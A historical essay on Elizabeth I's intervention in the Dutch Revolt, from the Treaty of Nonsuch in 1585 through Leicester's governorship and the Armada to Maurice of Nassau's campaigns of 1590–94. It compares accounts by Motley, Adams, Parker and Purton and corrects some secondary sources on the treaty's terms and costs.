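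Lord Burghley, the lord treasurer, was most worried about the scale of the war. In a paper of July 1585 he warned that Elizabeth would have to defend Ireland, the part of her realm nearest to Spain, and all of England's long coastline. He wrote that the Guises now controlled France and would make trouble for her through Scotland, that she would certainly have no allies, and that the war would be greater than any in living memory. Burghley wrote the paper partly to counter the Dutch demand that she pay a third of the cost, so he had reason to make the prospects look bleak. But he was right about the allies. Thomas Bodley had gone to Denmark and the German Protestant princes that spring to propose a league, and had returned without any commitments. The rulers he approached thought Elizabeth was acting out of fear for herself, and they disliked Calvinists.

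Burghley drafted many of the negotiating papers himself, including a list of the towns England should demand. This contradicts History Learning Site's claim that he stayed out of the discussions, though not its claim that he opposed intervention.

In May 1585 Philip seized English, Dutch and German ships in Spanish ports. The English feared that he would use these ships against them, and Elizabeth seized Spanish ships in return. Peace with Spain was now worth much less, and the merchants who traded there had less reason to defend it.

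### Why Elizabeth refused the sovereignty

The Dutch envoys reached London early in July with instructions to offer Elizabeth the sovereignty and to ask for help on other terms only if she refused. The offer did not have unanimous support at home, as the town of Gouda was willing to vote to request aid but not to accept a new ruler.

The envoys' spokesman, Joos de Menin, told Elizabeth that joining Holland, Zeeland, Utrecht and Friesland to England would give her command of the ocean. In writing, the envoys added that the provinces needed a common sovereign to make them act together. Each province had its own laws and magistrates and took no orders from the others, so each tried to escape its share of the taxes, and they missed good military opportunities.

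Elizabeth thanked the Dutch envoys warmly but declined sovereignty, because a sovereign would have to defend the provinces permanently and at her own expense. Burghley and Walsingham kept asking how the Dutch would repay her, and the envoys replied that once she owned the country there would be nothing to repay. She also still hoped for a negotiated peace that left Philip as a ruler with limited powers, and he could hardly agree to one if she had taken his title. She refused a permanent protectorate as well, but offered help for the length of the war.

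In *History of the United Netherlands from the Death of William the Silent*, the American historian Motley observes that the Dutch preferred to offer the Queen sovereignty in return for her help, while she preferred money. They were most reluctant to mortgage Flushing, a port that controlled the approach to Antwerp, but she would not act without it.

The bargaining took most of the spring and summer. In May Elizabeth was close to sending 4,000 men to relieve Antwerp before any treaty, but her agent in Zeeland reported that the Dutch were about to save the city without her, and she decided to wait. The delay made relief much less likely, though Motley is too confident in thinking it almost certain that those men would have won the battle on the Kouwenstein dyke. The troops still had to be raised and shipped, and the rebels' attack on the dyke failed after they had already gained a footing.

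### The terms of Nonsuch

The two sides signed the treaty at Nonsuch Palace in Surrey on 20 August 1585 (10 August in England, which still used the old calendar). Antwerp had surrendered to Parma three days earlier, but the news reached the palace two days after the signing. The fall of Antwerp therefore cannot have prompted Elizabeth's decision, although Cannon says it did in *Nonsuch, treaty of*. The loss did lead her to send more men. The eighteenth-century Dutch historian Wagenaar summarises the treaty clause by clause in *Vaderlandsche historie. Deel 8*.

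The envoys had asked for 10,000 infantry and 2,000 cavalry, and had authority to settle for half that. The August treaty gave them 4,000 infantry and 400 cavalry at the Queen's expense for as long as the war lasted, plus 700 men to garrison the towns she was to receive as security. In September she raised the field force to 5,000 infantry and 1,000 cavalry. The two governments then argued for weeks over whether the garrisons should count towards that number. Davison agreed that they would be additional without waiting for the Queen's approval, because he feared that some of the Dutch were about to make terms with Parma. This added 700 men at Flushing and 450 at Brill, bringing the total to 7,150.

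The Queen was to appoint a high-ranking Protestant commander, who would also be her governor-general in the provinces. He and two other Englishmen would sit on the Council of State, which ran the war from day to day. With the Council, he could reform tax collection, dismiss superfluous officials and restore military discipline. When a province needed a governor, its States would name two or three candidates, and he and the Council would choose one. He could hire foreign troops only with the consent of the States General, and he could not alter the country's religion or privileges. An English draft had demanded absolute authority in civil and military matters, and the Dutch had bargained hard to limit it. But the treaty left unclear who would prevail if the governor-general and the States disagreed, and the Earl of Leicester, whom Elizabeth sent as governor-general, soon quarrelled with them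 over this.

The States promised not to negotiate with the enemy without the Queen's knowledge, and she promised not to deal with Spain about the provinces without the advice and consent of the States General. If she sent a fleet against the enemy in the Channel or off the Low Countries, the States would match it ship for ship up to a fixed limit. An English admiral would command both fleets, which would divide the plunder equally.

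The States had to repay everything Elizabeth spent. The envoys had proposed ten yearly instalments, and Burghley wrote in the margin that this was a long time. The final text required the States to repay the first year's costs within a year of the peace and the rest in equal parts over the following four years. They did not finish paying until 1616.

Until she was repaid, Elizabeth would hold the cautionary towns, as the English called the places pledged to them. Her officers were not to interfere in civil government there, and she could not tax the inhabitants. English soldiers would pay the same duties as other garrisons and have one church in each town for their own services. The citizens would swear loyalty to her, but after repayment she had to return the towns to the States and to nobody else. Holding Flushing and Brill also allowed English troops to deny Parma the mouths of the Scheldt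 and the Maas, where he would otherwise have had good harbours for an invasion.

### Two towns and no cash subsidy

Modern accounts differ on the number of cautionary towns. The treaty names two, Flushing and Brill, together with the castle of Rammekens near Flushing and two small forts near Brill. Weapons and Warfare reaches four by counting Rammekens as a town and adding Walcheren, the island on which Flushing stands. The separate agreement for the relief of Antwerp, signed on 12 August, may also cause confusion, because the English had asked for Sluys and Ostend as security for it. That agreement lost its purpose when Antwerp fell. The States also let the Queen quarter some of her 5,000 foot soldiers in one town or fort of her choice in each of the other provinces, but those places did not secure the debt.

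Some accounts, including Lives and Letters' *IV. The end of Nonsuch*, also describe an annual subsidy, often put at 600,000 florins. Wagenaar's summary contains no such payment. Under the treaty, the Queen undertook to maintain soldiers, and the debt was whatever they cost her. In her speech of 5 August, as Motley reports it, she remarked that the envoys would apparently have been content with money instead of men.

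The envoys' own rates show where 600,000 florins probably came from. They reckoned ten florins, or one pound, a month for a foot soldier including his officers, and three times that for a cavalryman. At ten florins a month, 5,000 foot cost exactly 600,000 florins a year. The smaller force in the August treaty, with its 400 horse, comes to 624,000. On either reckoning the figure is the price of troops. It also understates what Elizabeth had taken on by the autumn:

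| Force | Men | Florins a year |
|---|---|---|
| Foot in the field | 5,000 | 600,000 |
| Horse | 1,000 | 360,000 |
| Garrisons of the cautionary towns | 1,150 | 138,000 |
| Total | 7,150 | 1,098,000 |

The total was about £110,000 a year before transport and equipment, nearly as much as Elizabeth had spent on indirect aid since 1576. The Dutch told her ministers that they had 30,000 foot and 2,000 horse of their own. Four provinces promised 200,000 florins a month for six months, and another 70,000 for ships. If they paid in full, she would bear about a quarter of the combined cost. But Jacob Valcke, one of the Dutch envoys, had admitted in June that the provinces would probably pay less than they offered, because towns kept their contributions and officials stole from the common fund.

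The English took over Brill and Flushing in October, and Brill welcomed them with bonfires and bells. According to the *Preface* to the Calendar of State Papers Foreign (1921), the companies for Flushing had spent ten days in open boats in the rain, at times without bread or drink. Many of the men arrived sick and ragged, and none had any pay. Davison borrowed on his own credit to clothe and feed them, and calculated that the Queen had so far spent no more than five or six thousand pounds. She had still not declared war on Spain, and when her general, John Norris, captured a fort near Arnhem that month, she congratulated him but reminded him that she had ordered him to stay on the defensive.

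## Leicester's expedition and the Armada, 1585–1588

At the end of 1585 Robert Dudley, Earl of Leicester, landed at Flushing to take up the post of governor-general that the treaty had created. He was the Queen's favourite and one of the chief advocates of war with Spain at her court. The Dutch towns greeted him with processions, bonfires and banquets. In January 1586 he accepted a much grander position from the States General. Tudor Times' *Robert Dudley* describes his acceptance as a direct breach of Elizabeth's orders.

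### A title the Queen had not allowed

The States made Leicester "governor absolute", with command of the troops, control over taxes and customs, and the right to appoint civil and military officers. Motley observes in Project Gutenberg's *History of the United Netherlands, 1586d* that only a sovereign could delegate that much power. Elizabeth had refused the sovereignty, so it was the States who could grant this power, and Leicester received it from them while remaining her general. Motley thinks she was partly to blame, because she had wanted the commander of a few thousand auxiliaries to have the authority of a viceroy.

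Elizabeth was furious, partly because Leicester's title endangered the compromise she still wanted with Philip. She rebuked Leicester publicly and sent Sir Thomas Heneage to complain to the States. She never formally cancelled the title, but the Dutch now knew that she did not support it. Tudor Times quotes Leicester's complaint about "a monstrous government where so many heads rule". He went home in November 1586 without settling whether he or the States had the final say.

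Parma had taken Grave, a fortified town on the Maas, in 1586. In January 1587 two English officers appointed by Leicester, Sir William Stanley and Rowland York, handed him Deventer and a fort near Zutphen. The loss of Deventer exposed Holland to attack from the east, and Dutch officials now had to consider whether an English garrison might sell the town it was guarding.

### Money, food and command

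Lord Buckhurst went to the Netherlands in the spring of 1587 to repair relations. The States asked for the Queen to pay two-thirds of the war's extraordinary costs. He refused, but suggested to London that she lend them £50,000. British History Online's *Calendar of State Papers Foreign* (1929), an introduction to the English government's papers from that year, recounts that she reprimanded him for even considering a loan. Walsingham warned him that no argument "that breedeth charges" would be acceptable. Soon afterwards Buckhurst received a secret order to kidnap Count Hohenlohe, a German general in Dutch service whom English agents blamed for most of the trouble. Buckhurst was trying to win Hohenlohe over at the time and did not act on the order.

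Both governments held back money. Elizabeth hoped for peace and thought the States were not doing their share. The States did not want to pay soldiers whom Leicester might use against them. The garrison of Flushing went twelve months without pay. Eleven English companies in Dutch service could barely muster 1,000 men, and at Ostend the soldiers pulled down half the houses for firewood. So many men deserted that Parma could form two companies of Englishmen.

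Food was another cause of dispute. The winter of 1586–87 brought famine to the Low Countries, and Elizabeth's government assumed that Parma's hungry army could not besiege anything that year. In May she told Buckhurst that she saw no need for the field army the States were planning. But Parma seized stores in the towns he held and bought more food from France, the Baltic, and even Holland and Zeeland, where, the English complained, the States licensed the trade. When Leicester returned that summer, he had instructions to insist above all on control of the money and the right to punish anyone who fed the enemy. He never gained effective use of either power.

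Leicester and the States also disagreed about who commanded the army. The States had put Maurice of Nassau in command of their field force, with Hohenlohe as his deputy, and told Elizabeth that the arrangement was provisional. The States trusted Sir John Norris more than any other English officer, but Leicester hated him and had him recalled.

### The loss of Sluis

Parma's siege of Sluis, a port on the Flemish coast, showed how much harm these quarrels could do. He feinted at Ostend on 8 June 1587 and moved to Sluis four days later with about 6,000 infantry, 2,000 cavalry and thirty large guns. (English records date all these events ten days earlier.) The garrison numbered about 1,700 men, 550 of them English. A search had found food for only eleven days, but the English governor of Flushing sent more grain before Parma closed the channel to the sea.

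Leicester landed on 6 July with some 3,000 new soldiers who had neither arms nor armour. He had asked the States to supply both, but they had not. Hohenlohe took the Dutch field army off to another district, supposedly to distract Parma. The States refused to attempt a relief by sea unless Leicester also threatened the besiegers by land. On 3 August 4,000 of his foot and 400 horse marched out of Ostend, found Parma in a strong position and turned back. The Dutch fleet sailed away the next day to escape bad weather, and on 5 August the town surrendered. A Spanish vice-admiral later admitted that his orders had been to withdraw if relief ships appeared.

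According to English reports, Parma lost 5,000 to 6,000 men in the siege. That seems too high for an army that began with 8,000, even with the reinforcements he received. But the siege was certainly harder than he had expected, and a determined attempt to relieve the town by sea might have saved it.

Elizabeth cared about defending Flanders because its ports faced England. Holland and Zeeland had less reason to want it back, since they had taken over much of the trade that Flanders lost when Parma reconquered it. They also resisted giving Flemish deputies seats in the States General.

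### Elizabeth's own negotiations

Elizabeth had promised at Nonsuch not to deal with Spain about the provinces without the consent of the States General. Lives and Letters counts at least five peace negotiations that England encouraged between 1585 and the summer of 1588. In 1587 she was corresponding with Parma through a merchant named de Loo. Religious toleration was the main obstacle. Philip would never grant it formally, but Elizabeth thought he might agree to overlook Protestant worship.

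Elizabeth ordered first Buckhurst and then Leicester to persuade the Dutch. Both thought the order disastrous and delayed carrying it out. Leicester even withheld Elizabeth's letter to the States General because it made him look disobedient. News of the talks spread anyway. Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, the leading statesman of Holland, produced a copy of Leicester's instructions in the States General and argued that Elizabeth had sent him to seize their towns and force a peace on them. His suspicion had some basis, since the instructions told Leicester to threaten the States with the loss of her support.

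Norris, although in disgrace, wrote a paper opposing a separate peace. Like Roger Williams before him, he argued that Philip needed Dutch shipping to attack England. If Philip recovered Holland or Zeeland, Elizabeth would have to pay for a permanent fleet and for her garrisons at Flushing and Brill, which together would cost as much as all the aid she was now sending. Elizabeth decided in December 1587 to negotiate even if the States stayed out, and the talks opened at Bourbourg in Flanders the following year. According to *The Armada Campaign of 1588* (Adams, 1988), Philip and Parma did not expect a settlement and encouraged her because the talks helped conceal their preparations for an invasion.

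By then Leicester had lost his struggle with the States. They had arrested his secretary and taken his papers. Enkhuizen had shut its gates against him, and the States of Holland had severely punished a revolt in his favour at Leiden. Elizabeth recalled him in November 1587 and gave his successor, Lord Willoughby, only military duties. British History Online calls Leicester's second term a complete failure and blames his temper and poor planning, but doubts that a wiser man would have done much better. Leicester had spent heavily from his own pocket and claimed to have lost £25,000 on his first expedition.

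Leicester's failure helped the Dutch in one respect, because Maurice and Oldenbarnevelt took over the military and civil leadership that the English had held. Their supporters had worked out that Elizabeth was helping the Dutch for her own safety, so they were confident she would not abandon them however badly they treated her governor.

### Why Philip attacked England

English aid had not saved Grave or Sluis, but Parker argues that the Treaty of Nonsuch led Philip to shift his resources from the reconquest of the Low Countries to an invasion of England. Philip had other grievances. Sir Francis Drake's voyage round the world in 1577–80 had shown how easily raiders could reach Spain's possessions in the Indies. England was also sheltering Dom Antonio, who claimed the Portuguese throne that Philip had taken in 1580. When the Marquis of Santa Cruz, Philip's leading admiral, proposed invading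 England in 1583, Parma advised finishing the war in the Low Countries first.

In the summer of 1585 Elizabeth sent troops to the Dutch and allowed Drake to raid the West Indies. According to Adams, these two acts together persuaded Philip to attack England. Most of the advisers he consulted that winter preferred some kind of attack on England to a long defensive war. Philip hoped that one great expedition would cost less than defending his empire year after year.

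Leicester and Walsingham supported Drake's voyages partly because they expected captured treasure to pay for the army in the Low Countries. His West Indies expedition and his raid on Cadiz in the spring of 1587 both covered their costs but left nothing over for the troops. Drake achieved more militarily. Santa Cruz had to spend July to September 1587 at sea protecting the silver fleet from him, and came back with only 31 ships fit to sail against England. Historians disagree about how far the attack on Cadiz itself delayed the invasion, but it made Philip more determined to launch it.

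The decision took pressure off the Dutch almost at once. After Sluis, Parma undertook no other important operation in 1587. He was gathering troops, boats and sailors for the crossing to England, and kept most of his army waiting for it until August 1588. Schokkenbroek, in *The Growth of a Nation*, believes that Parma could otherwise have invaded Zeeland from the south and Holland from the east, and might well have ended the revolt. He admits that he is judging with hindsight. Sluis had occupied Parma's best troops for nearly two months, and Zeeland was much harder to reach, so a quick victory was far from certain. But the Dutch were badly divided in 1587, and the army they faced spent the next campaigning season preparing to invade England.

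### How the invasion was supposed to work

In the winter of 1585–86 Santa Cruz proposed an invasion with 510 ships and an army of 55,000 men. Parma suggested sending his own soldiers across the Channel in barges to land by surprise in Kent. Philip combined the two ideas in September 1587, because using Parma's army meant transporting far fewer men from Spain.

The Armada was to sail from Lisbon straight up the Channel with 16,000 soldiers, siege guns, mules and supplies. Philip ordered it to "the cape of Margate", which Adams takes to mean the Downs, a sheltered anchorage off the east coast of Kent near good landing beaches. There it would hold off the English fleet while Parma brought his army over from the Flemish ports in barges. Parma was supposed to have 30,000 to 40,000 men, and 6,000 of the fleet's soldiers would join him. The combined army would then advance on London.

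By early 1588 several of these assumptions no longer held. Parma had only 18,000 men fit for the invasion, so he now badly needed the reinforcements from Spain. The English and Dutch were on the alert, which ruled out surprise. Santa Cruz died in February, and his successor, the Duke of Medina Sidonia, worried that he had no secure harbour to reassemble the fleet in after a storm. In June, after bad weather had driven him into Corunna, he advised Philip to call off the expedition. Parma recommended making peace, but Philip ordered the fleet to continue.

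Medina Sidonia carried a sealed letter for Parma in case the invasion went badly. It set out a compromise under which England would leave the Low Countries, tolerate Catholics and pay compensation for Drake's raids. Philip had no comparable plan for victory and had made no serious attempt to organise a Catholic rising. He cared more about ending English interference than about conquering and converting the country.

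### Where the plan broke down

The Armada left Lisbon at the end of May with 130 ships and about 30,000 men, and 124 ships reached the Channel two months later. The English had mobilised 197. Both fleets included many small or slow vessels, and about fifty ships on each side did most of the fighting. The English ships were easier to handle and had more heavy guns, but after a week they had used up much of their ammunition without breaking the Spanish formation.

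On 6 August Medina Sidonia anchored off Calais because he feared the tides would carry his ships past the point where he could meet Parma. He was about 25 miles from Parma's army. He sent word to Parma at once, but the message did not reach Bruges until 8 August. Parma had sent him one officer in April and very little since. They had not settled exactly where they would meet, or whether Parma should send boats to help the fleet before it had secured the crossing.

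Parma's barges were troop transports and could not fight their way through the Dutch blockade of the Flemish coast. Adams counts 90 ships in the fleet that Holland and Zeeland had assembled for the blockade, while Motley (Project Gutenberg) gives about 150 vessels, including small craft that worked among the sandbanks. The Armada's big ships could not drive the Dutch off because the water there was too shallow (Weapons and Warfare, *The Armada the Combat*, 2015). Four oared galleys that needed less depth had set out with the Armada but never reached the Channel.

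Flushing would have given the fleet a deep harbour close to Parma's troops. Parma had wanted to capture it before any invasion, and Schokkenbroek calls it an almost ideal shelter for the heavy Spanish ships. But the English garrison that Elizabeth had insisted on in 1585 still held it. If Medina Sidonia had reached the Downs, he could have managed without a port on the continent, but Parma's barges would still have had to get past the Dutch.

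At midnight on 7 August the English sent burning ships into the anchorage. The Spanish captains cut their anchor cables, and the tide carried their ships up the coast. The English attacked at close range the next day off Gravelines, sinking one ship and driving three aground. The Dutch, with English help, captured two of these, the galleons *San Mateo* and *San Felipe*. Parma's men had started boarding their barges, but when he reached Dunkirk at midday on 9 August he learned that a gale had already blown the fleet into the North Sea. Medina Sidonia had to return to Spain round Scotland and Ireland.

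Adams regards the halt at Calais as the turning point. Schokkenbroek describes the Dutch share in the Armada's defeat as fairly modest, which is reasonable if he means the fighting at sea. The Dutch blockade was more important, because it meant that even an undamaged Spanish fleet could not simply collect Parma's army. It also helped more than the auxiliary squadron the Dutch owed Elizabeth under the treaty. When they sent the squadron that summer, her commanders judged it useless and sent it back, and it joined the ships off Flanders.

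### Losses and the bill

Spain lost about forty ships, only six of them in the Channel fighting. Most of the others foundered on the voyage home or broke up on the coasts of Scotland and Ireland. Adams estimates that about 20,000 men died, two-thirds of the total, but estimates collected by Surf Wiki start at 11,000. The English had no more than a hundred killed and wounded in battle, though disease probably killed many more in their crowded ships.

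In the autumn Parma besieged Bergen op Zoom, one of the last rebel-held towns in Brabant, but failed to take it.

The English navy cost about £150,000 in 1588, a third of it for food, and the government borrowed £130,000 between January and August. At four ducats to the pound, the navy cost about 600,000 ducats, while Drelichman and Voth estimate that outfitting the Armada cost about ten million. The Spanish figure includes several years of preparations, which exaggerates the difference, but Philip clearly spent many times as much as Elizabeth.

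Drelichman and Voth equate the Armada's cost of ten million ducats with roughly two years of total revenue, but in their own table revenue averages 9.6 million a year for 1585–1596. On that figure, the Armada cost little more than one year's revenue. At the previous decade's average of 7.9 million, it cost about fifteen months' revenue. Two years would be about right if they meant revenue after debt payments, which took 4.7 million a year and left 4.9 million. They specify total revenue, however, so one year or a little more is the safer estimate.

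They calculate that Spain then spent about as much again rebuilding the fleet to defend itself against English and French attacks. Together, the two sums equal roughly a quarter of Castile's military spending from 1585 to 1596. Spain did get a better navy for the money. Adams notes that it now created a permanent Atlantic fleet and a central naval administration, both of which it had lacked in 1588.

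To help pay for all this, Philip asked the Cortes in 1590 for the *millones*, a new set of taxes on goods. The cities resisted, as they had in 1574, but the Crown began collecting the tax in 1591. In return, the cities limited his power to impose levies on them and gained, for the first time, some control over how he spent the money.

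## Spain's intervention in France and the Dutch recovery, 1589–1594

After the Armada, Philip sent Parma to France rather than back to finish the war against the Dutch. Purton, in *Politics and War in the Sixteenth Century State*, an Oxford thesis on how the Dutch ran their war, finds that, with one exception, most of Spain's strength went to the French war from 1589 to 1598. In the first five of those years, Maurice of Nassau recovered Breda, the line of the IJssel and the whole north-east.

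### A Protestant heir to the French throne

Henry III had lost Paris to the Catholic League in May 1588, when the citizens rose against his Swiss troops. That December he had his bodyguards kill the League's leader, the Duke of Guise. He then allied with his Huguenot heir, Henry of Navarre, and they besieged Paris at the end of July 1589. A friar stabbed Henry III on 1 August, and the king died the next day. The besieging army soon fell apart, according to History of War's *Siege of Paris, 30 July- c.5/6 August 1589*. Navarre inherited the throne as Henry IV, but many of his Catholic subjects would not obey a Protestant.

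The League recognised Henry's elderly Catholic uncle, the Cardinal of Bourbon, as Charles X, but the cardinal was Henry's prisoner and died in 1590. Philip's own candidate was his daughter Isabella, a granddaughter of Henry II of France through her mother. The Salic law stood in her way because it barred women and their descendants from the French throne. According to Motley (2004), in *History of the United Netherlands, 1590b*, Alba had dismissed this law as a "pleasantry". Motley believes that Philip wanted the whole kingdom, would have accepted Brittany at first, and meant to attack England again once he held the French coast.

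Philip's more urgent aim was to keep Henry off the French throne, though Motley, who detested Philip, tends to credit him with a master plan. Philip had been paying the League since the treaty of Joinville. His war in the Low Countries had depended on French weakness since the 1560s, and a Protestant king in firm control of France would have ended that weakness. Philip also had more money than before. Purton points out that growing shipments of American silver encouraged him to open new fronts that even this larger income could not support.

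Parma wanted to make peace with the Dutch first. In 1589 he proposed letting them hold Calvinist services in private, in certain areas only. Parker (2006), in *El ejército de Flandes y el Camino Español (1567-1659)*, quotes the reply of Philip's closest advisers that the king had spent too much money and lost too many lives refusing religious concessions to make one now. They also admitted that conquering the provinces would mean an endless war. Early in 1591 Philip's secretary, Mateo Vázquez, warned him that his wars had depopulated Castile and that everything there might suddenly collapse. Philip said he used the Netherlands as his base against France because he could hurt a French king most from there. Parker objects that this was a reason to settle with the Dutch. By fighting on both fronts, Philip weakened his intervention in France as well.

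### Parma's marches to Paris and Rouen

Parma argued against the French war but reluctantly obeyed. He first sent 1,800 picked cavalry under Philip of Egmont, whose father Alba had executed in 1568. They joined the Duke of Mayenne, Guise's brother and the new leader of the League. On 14 March 1590 Henry met them at Ivry, west of Paris. Motley estimates Henry's army at about 3,000 horse and 12,000 foot, and Mayenne's at nearly 4,000 horse and at least 13,000 foot. Henry won, Egmont was killed, and by early May the royal army was blockading Paris.

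By August the Parisians were starving. Henry offered to pardon them if they surrendered within eight days, and they refused. Parma had meanwhile crossed the frontier with 12,000 infantry and 3,000 cavalry. On 23 August he joined Mayenne at Meaux, 28 miles east of the city. History of War's *Siege of Paris, 7 May-30 August 1590* puts their combined force at 18,000 foot and 5,000 horse. Henry had to leave his siege lines to face them. Parma avoided a battle and captured Lagny on the Marne, which reopened the river to boats carrying food. He then took Corbeil, on the Seine, and returned to the Netherlands in the autumn. Henry's men soon recaptured both towns, but food had reached Paris and the blockade was over.

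Parma had left Count Peter Ernst of Mansfeld in charge at Brussels and Francisco Verdugo in the north-east. Parker describes the Army of Flanders as about 70,000 men in as many as 200 garrisons. If it was near that size in 1590, Parma took only about a fifth of it to Paris, but he took the best troops, and the rest, spread evenly, would have come to fewer than 300 men per garrison. A garrison could still hold out for a time, but there was no longer much of an army to relieve it.

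Late in 1591 Henry besieged Rouen, the chief city of Normandy, with English and later Dutch help. Parma marched into France a second time that winter to relieve the city. He and Mayenne had well over 20,000 men between them, and some estimates approach 30,000. In April 1592 they forced Henry to give up the siege. Soon afterwards a musket ball hit Parma in the arm at Caudebec, and Henry's army, by now reinforced, trapped him against the Seine. He got his men across in boats and barges and marched them home. By the time Parma died at Arras on 3 December, while preparing a third expedition, Philip had already decided to dismiss him.

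### The towns Maurice took

| Date | Main gains | The royal field army at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 1590 | Breda | In the Low Countries, except for Egmont's cavalry |
| May–June 1591 | Zutphen, Deventer | In the Low Countries |
| September–October 1591 | Hulst, Nijmegen | Leaving for France |
| July 1592 | Steenwijk | Just back from Normandy |
| September 1592 | Coevorden | In the Low Countries, preparing to return to France |
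| June 1593 | Geertruidenberg | Split between Brabant and France |
| July 1594 | Groningen | Largely on the French border |

The French war had little to do with the capture of Breda, which came before Parma marched to Paris that summer. About seventy soldiers hid under the turf in a barge that carried fuel to the castle, came out at night and let Maurice's troops in.

Parma spent the first half of the 1591 campaigning season in the Low Countries and the second on his way to France, so the year is a fair test of how much his absence helped the Dutch. Maurice took Zutphen in about a week and Deventer, which Stanley had betrayed to Spain in 1587, in about ten days. Parma was too slow to relieve either. Maurice then planned to attack Steenwijk, but in July Parma marched to the Waal, where the Dutch had a fort opposite Nijmegen, and Maurice abandoned that plan and went to confront him. Parma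 lost a cavalry fight, withdrew, and left for France on Philip's orders. After he left, Maurice took Hulst in September and Nijmegen in October.

Purton thinks Maurice chose those two because they stood on the water and he could attack them quickly, with almost no risk of a battle in the open. He had good reason to avoid one, because his field army was probably much smaller than the 15,000 men Parma had taken to Paris. Maurice sent 2,000 men to France in 1592, and Purton calculates that they made up between a fifth and a quarter of his usual field army. That would put it at 8,000 to 10,000 men.

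The sieges of 1592 to 1594 lasted longer, which gave the royal army more time to respond. Steenwijk held out for about six weeks, and the Dutch knew that the enemy might have stopped them by acting sooner. Geertruidenberg took three months in 1593. Mansfeld had expected an attack on Flanders, and when he finally brought up a relief army, he could not get through Maurice's siege lines. The siege of Groningen in 1594 lasted two months, and Verdugo's unpaid troops were in mutiny by the time the city surrendered.

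Parker attributes the Dutch recovery mainly to the diversion of Spanish resources. He argues that the Armada and the French war used up most of what Philip had, and that the shortage caused the mutinies and defeats that let the Dutch recover the north-east. Purton agrees that the removal of Parma's best troops relieved the pressure on the Dutch more than anything else. But he shows that the French war had almost no influence on where the Dutch attacked. Maurice, his cousin William Louis of Nassau and Oldenbarnevelt had planned in 1589–90 to close the gaps in the frontier on the Rhine, on the IJssel and in the north-east. Henry looked close to victory at the time, so they were not counting on a long French war.

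The diversion of Spanish forces to France explains the fall of Hulst and Nijmegen best, since Maurice moved against them because Parma was leaving. It probably explains much of what followed too, because a strong and regularly paid army would have had weeks to reach Steenwijk or Groningen. It explains the fall of Zutphen and Deventer less well, because Parma was nearby, though his army was already worn down by its first march into France. Those towns fell mainly because Maurice moved quickly.

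### How the Dutch army became faster

In 1574 Requesens had despaired over sieges that averaged seven or eight months. Maurice's longest siege in these years took three months, and several took less than two weeks. His sieges were shorter partly because many of the garrisons he faced were small and unpaid, but his methods were also better.

The towns on Maurice's list stood on or near navigable rivers, so he could move heavy guns and supplies by barge. In 1591 he used the waterways to go from the IJssel to the north-east, back to the Waal, down to Flanders and up to Nijmegen in a single season, which an army hauling the same guns by road could not have done. Infantrymen generally considered digging beneath them and left it to conscripted peasants, but Maurice persuaded his own men to do it by paying them extra. They built trenches towards the town and a second line facing outwards, and this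 outer line defeated Mansfeld at Geertruidenberg.

The Dutch knew from experience that none of this would work with mutinous soldiers. Geertruidenberg's garrison, many of them English, had sold the town to Parma in 1589 in a dispute over pay. The States assigned each company to a province, which had to pay its wages, and they kept most of their troops on through the winter. French officers admired the order and discipline of the men Maurice sent them in 1592.

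Maurice is better known for drilling his troops. The historian Michael Roberts, whose argument *The Military Revolution 1560-1660 a Myth* examines, held that the new infantry tactics needed men who could march in step and move in unison. Training them was expensive, so governments could not afford to dismiss them each autumn, and Roberts therefore regarded Maurice as one of the first creators of a standing army. But the Army of Flanders had been a standing army since 1567. The timing of the drill does not fit the victories very well either. William Louis described the best-known exercise, in which ranks of musketeers fire in turn and file to the rear to reload, in a letter to Maurice in December 1594, five months after Groningen fell. Drill may have made the troops more orderly, but Maurice captured the towns by paying his soldiers, using artillery and digging siege works.

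The provinces limited Maurice's freedom to direct the war. They were so suspicious of one another that the Council of State could not move troops across a provincial border without an order from Maurice, which he signed as governor of the province concerned. *History of United Netherlands, 1590-92* stresses that he had no such authority as commander of the whole army. The provinces also quarrelled over targets. Holland wanted to attack Geertruidenberg in 1592, but Friesland threatened to obstruct the campaign unless Maurice cleared the north-east first, and Holland had to wait a year.

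### Holland's money

Holland contributed more than half of the common budget and paid for more than half of the army. It could also afford to cover other provinces when they refused, as in 1589, when it paid Utrecht's part of a subsidy to Henry IV after Utrecht said it could not. The money came mainly from excises, taxes on everyday goods such as beer, salt and fuel. Customs duties and fees for licences to trade with the enemy paid for much of the navy, and villages in Spanish territory paid the Dutch to leave them alone. An English traveller in 1595 found the taxes very heavy, but thought people bore them willingly for the sake of their freedom.

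Historians used to emphasise Holland's ability to borrow. The province had sold annuities backed by its excises since the 1540s, and citizens bought them readily. In *A 'financial revolution' reconsidered*, Fritschy finds that for several decades a "tax revolution" mattered much more than borrowing, which became important only after 1600. If she is right, Maurice paid for his campaigns of 1590–94 largely from current taxes. In *Public Finance of the Dutch Republic in Comparative Perspective* (2017), she argues that the provinces' combined ability to raise money counted for more than Holland's debt alone. She also thinks the republic owed more to its network of towns, with their institutions and varied economies, than to the profits of foreign trade. Purton puts trade first, and describes rulers who knew that merchants' wealth paid for the state.

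On either view, the Dutch could get money to their soldiers more easily than Philip could, despite his far larger revenue. They collected their taxes a few days' journey from the soldiers, in the currency the soldiers used, and needed no Genoese banker to deliver the money.

### English and Dutch help for Henry

Elizabeth had as much reason as the Dutch to keep Henry fighting, and she feared Spanish garrisons in the Channel ports. In the autumn of 1589 she lent him money and sent about 4,000 men to Normandy under Lord Willoughby. The force helped him recover several towns and went home after three months, by which time perhaps half the men were dead or disabled, mostly from disease.

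In October 1590 Don Juan del Águila landed in Brittany with 5,000 Spanish soldiers to support the Duke of Mercoeur, the League's governor there, and began fortifying Blavet, near the modern port of Lorient. A fleet based in Brittany could threaten both England and the route Dutch ships used to fetch salt from western France, and Henry had no navy to oppose it. In 1591 Elizabeth sent Sir John Norris with about 3,000 men. She wanted to take 3,000 English soldiers from the Netherlands for this war, and the States agreed only when she promised to replace them all.

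The same summer the Earl of Essex took 4,000 more men to Normandy to help Henry capture Rouen. Henry was not ready to begin the siege until November, by which time disease and desertion had ruined the English force. Essex left in January 1592, three months before Parma relieved the city. In May the League and the Spaniards routed the royalists and their English allies at Craon, on the border of Brittany. Elizabeth then demanded Sir Francis Vere and twenty more English companies from the Netherlands. Maurice, who was besieging Steenwijk, threatened to abandon the campaign if they left.

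The expeditions to Normandy achieved little beyond helping Henry to survive. The one to Brittany eventually had a clear success in November 1594, when Norris and a French army, supported by English ships, stormed a new Spanish fort at Crozon that would have controlled the entrance to Brest. Philip kept Blavet but did not get Brest, the best harbour on that coast.

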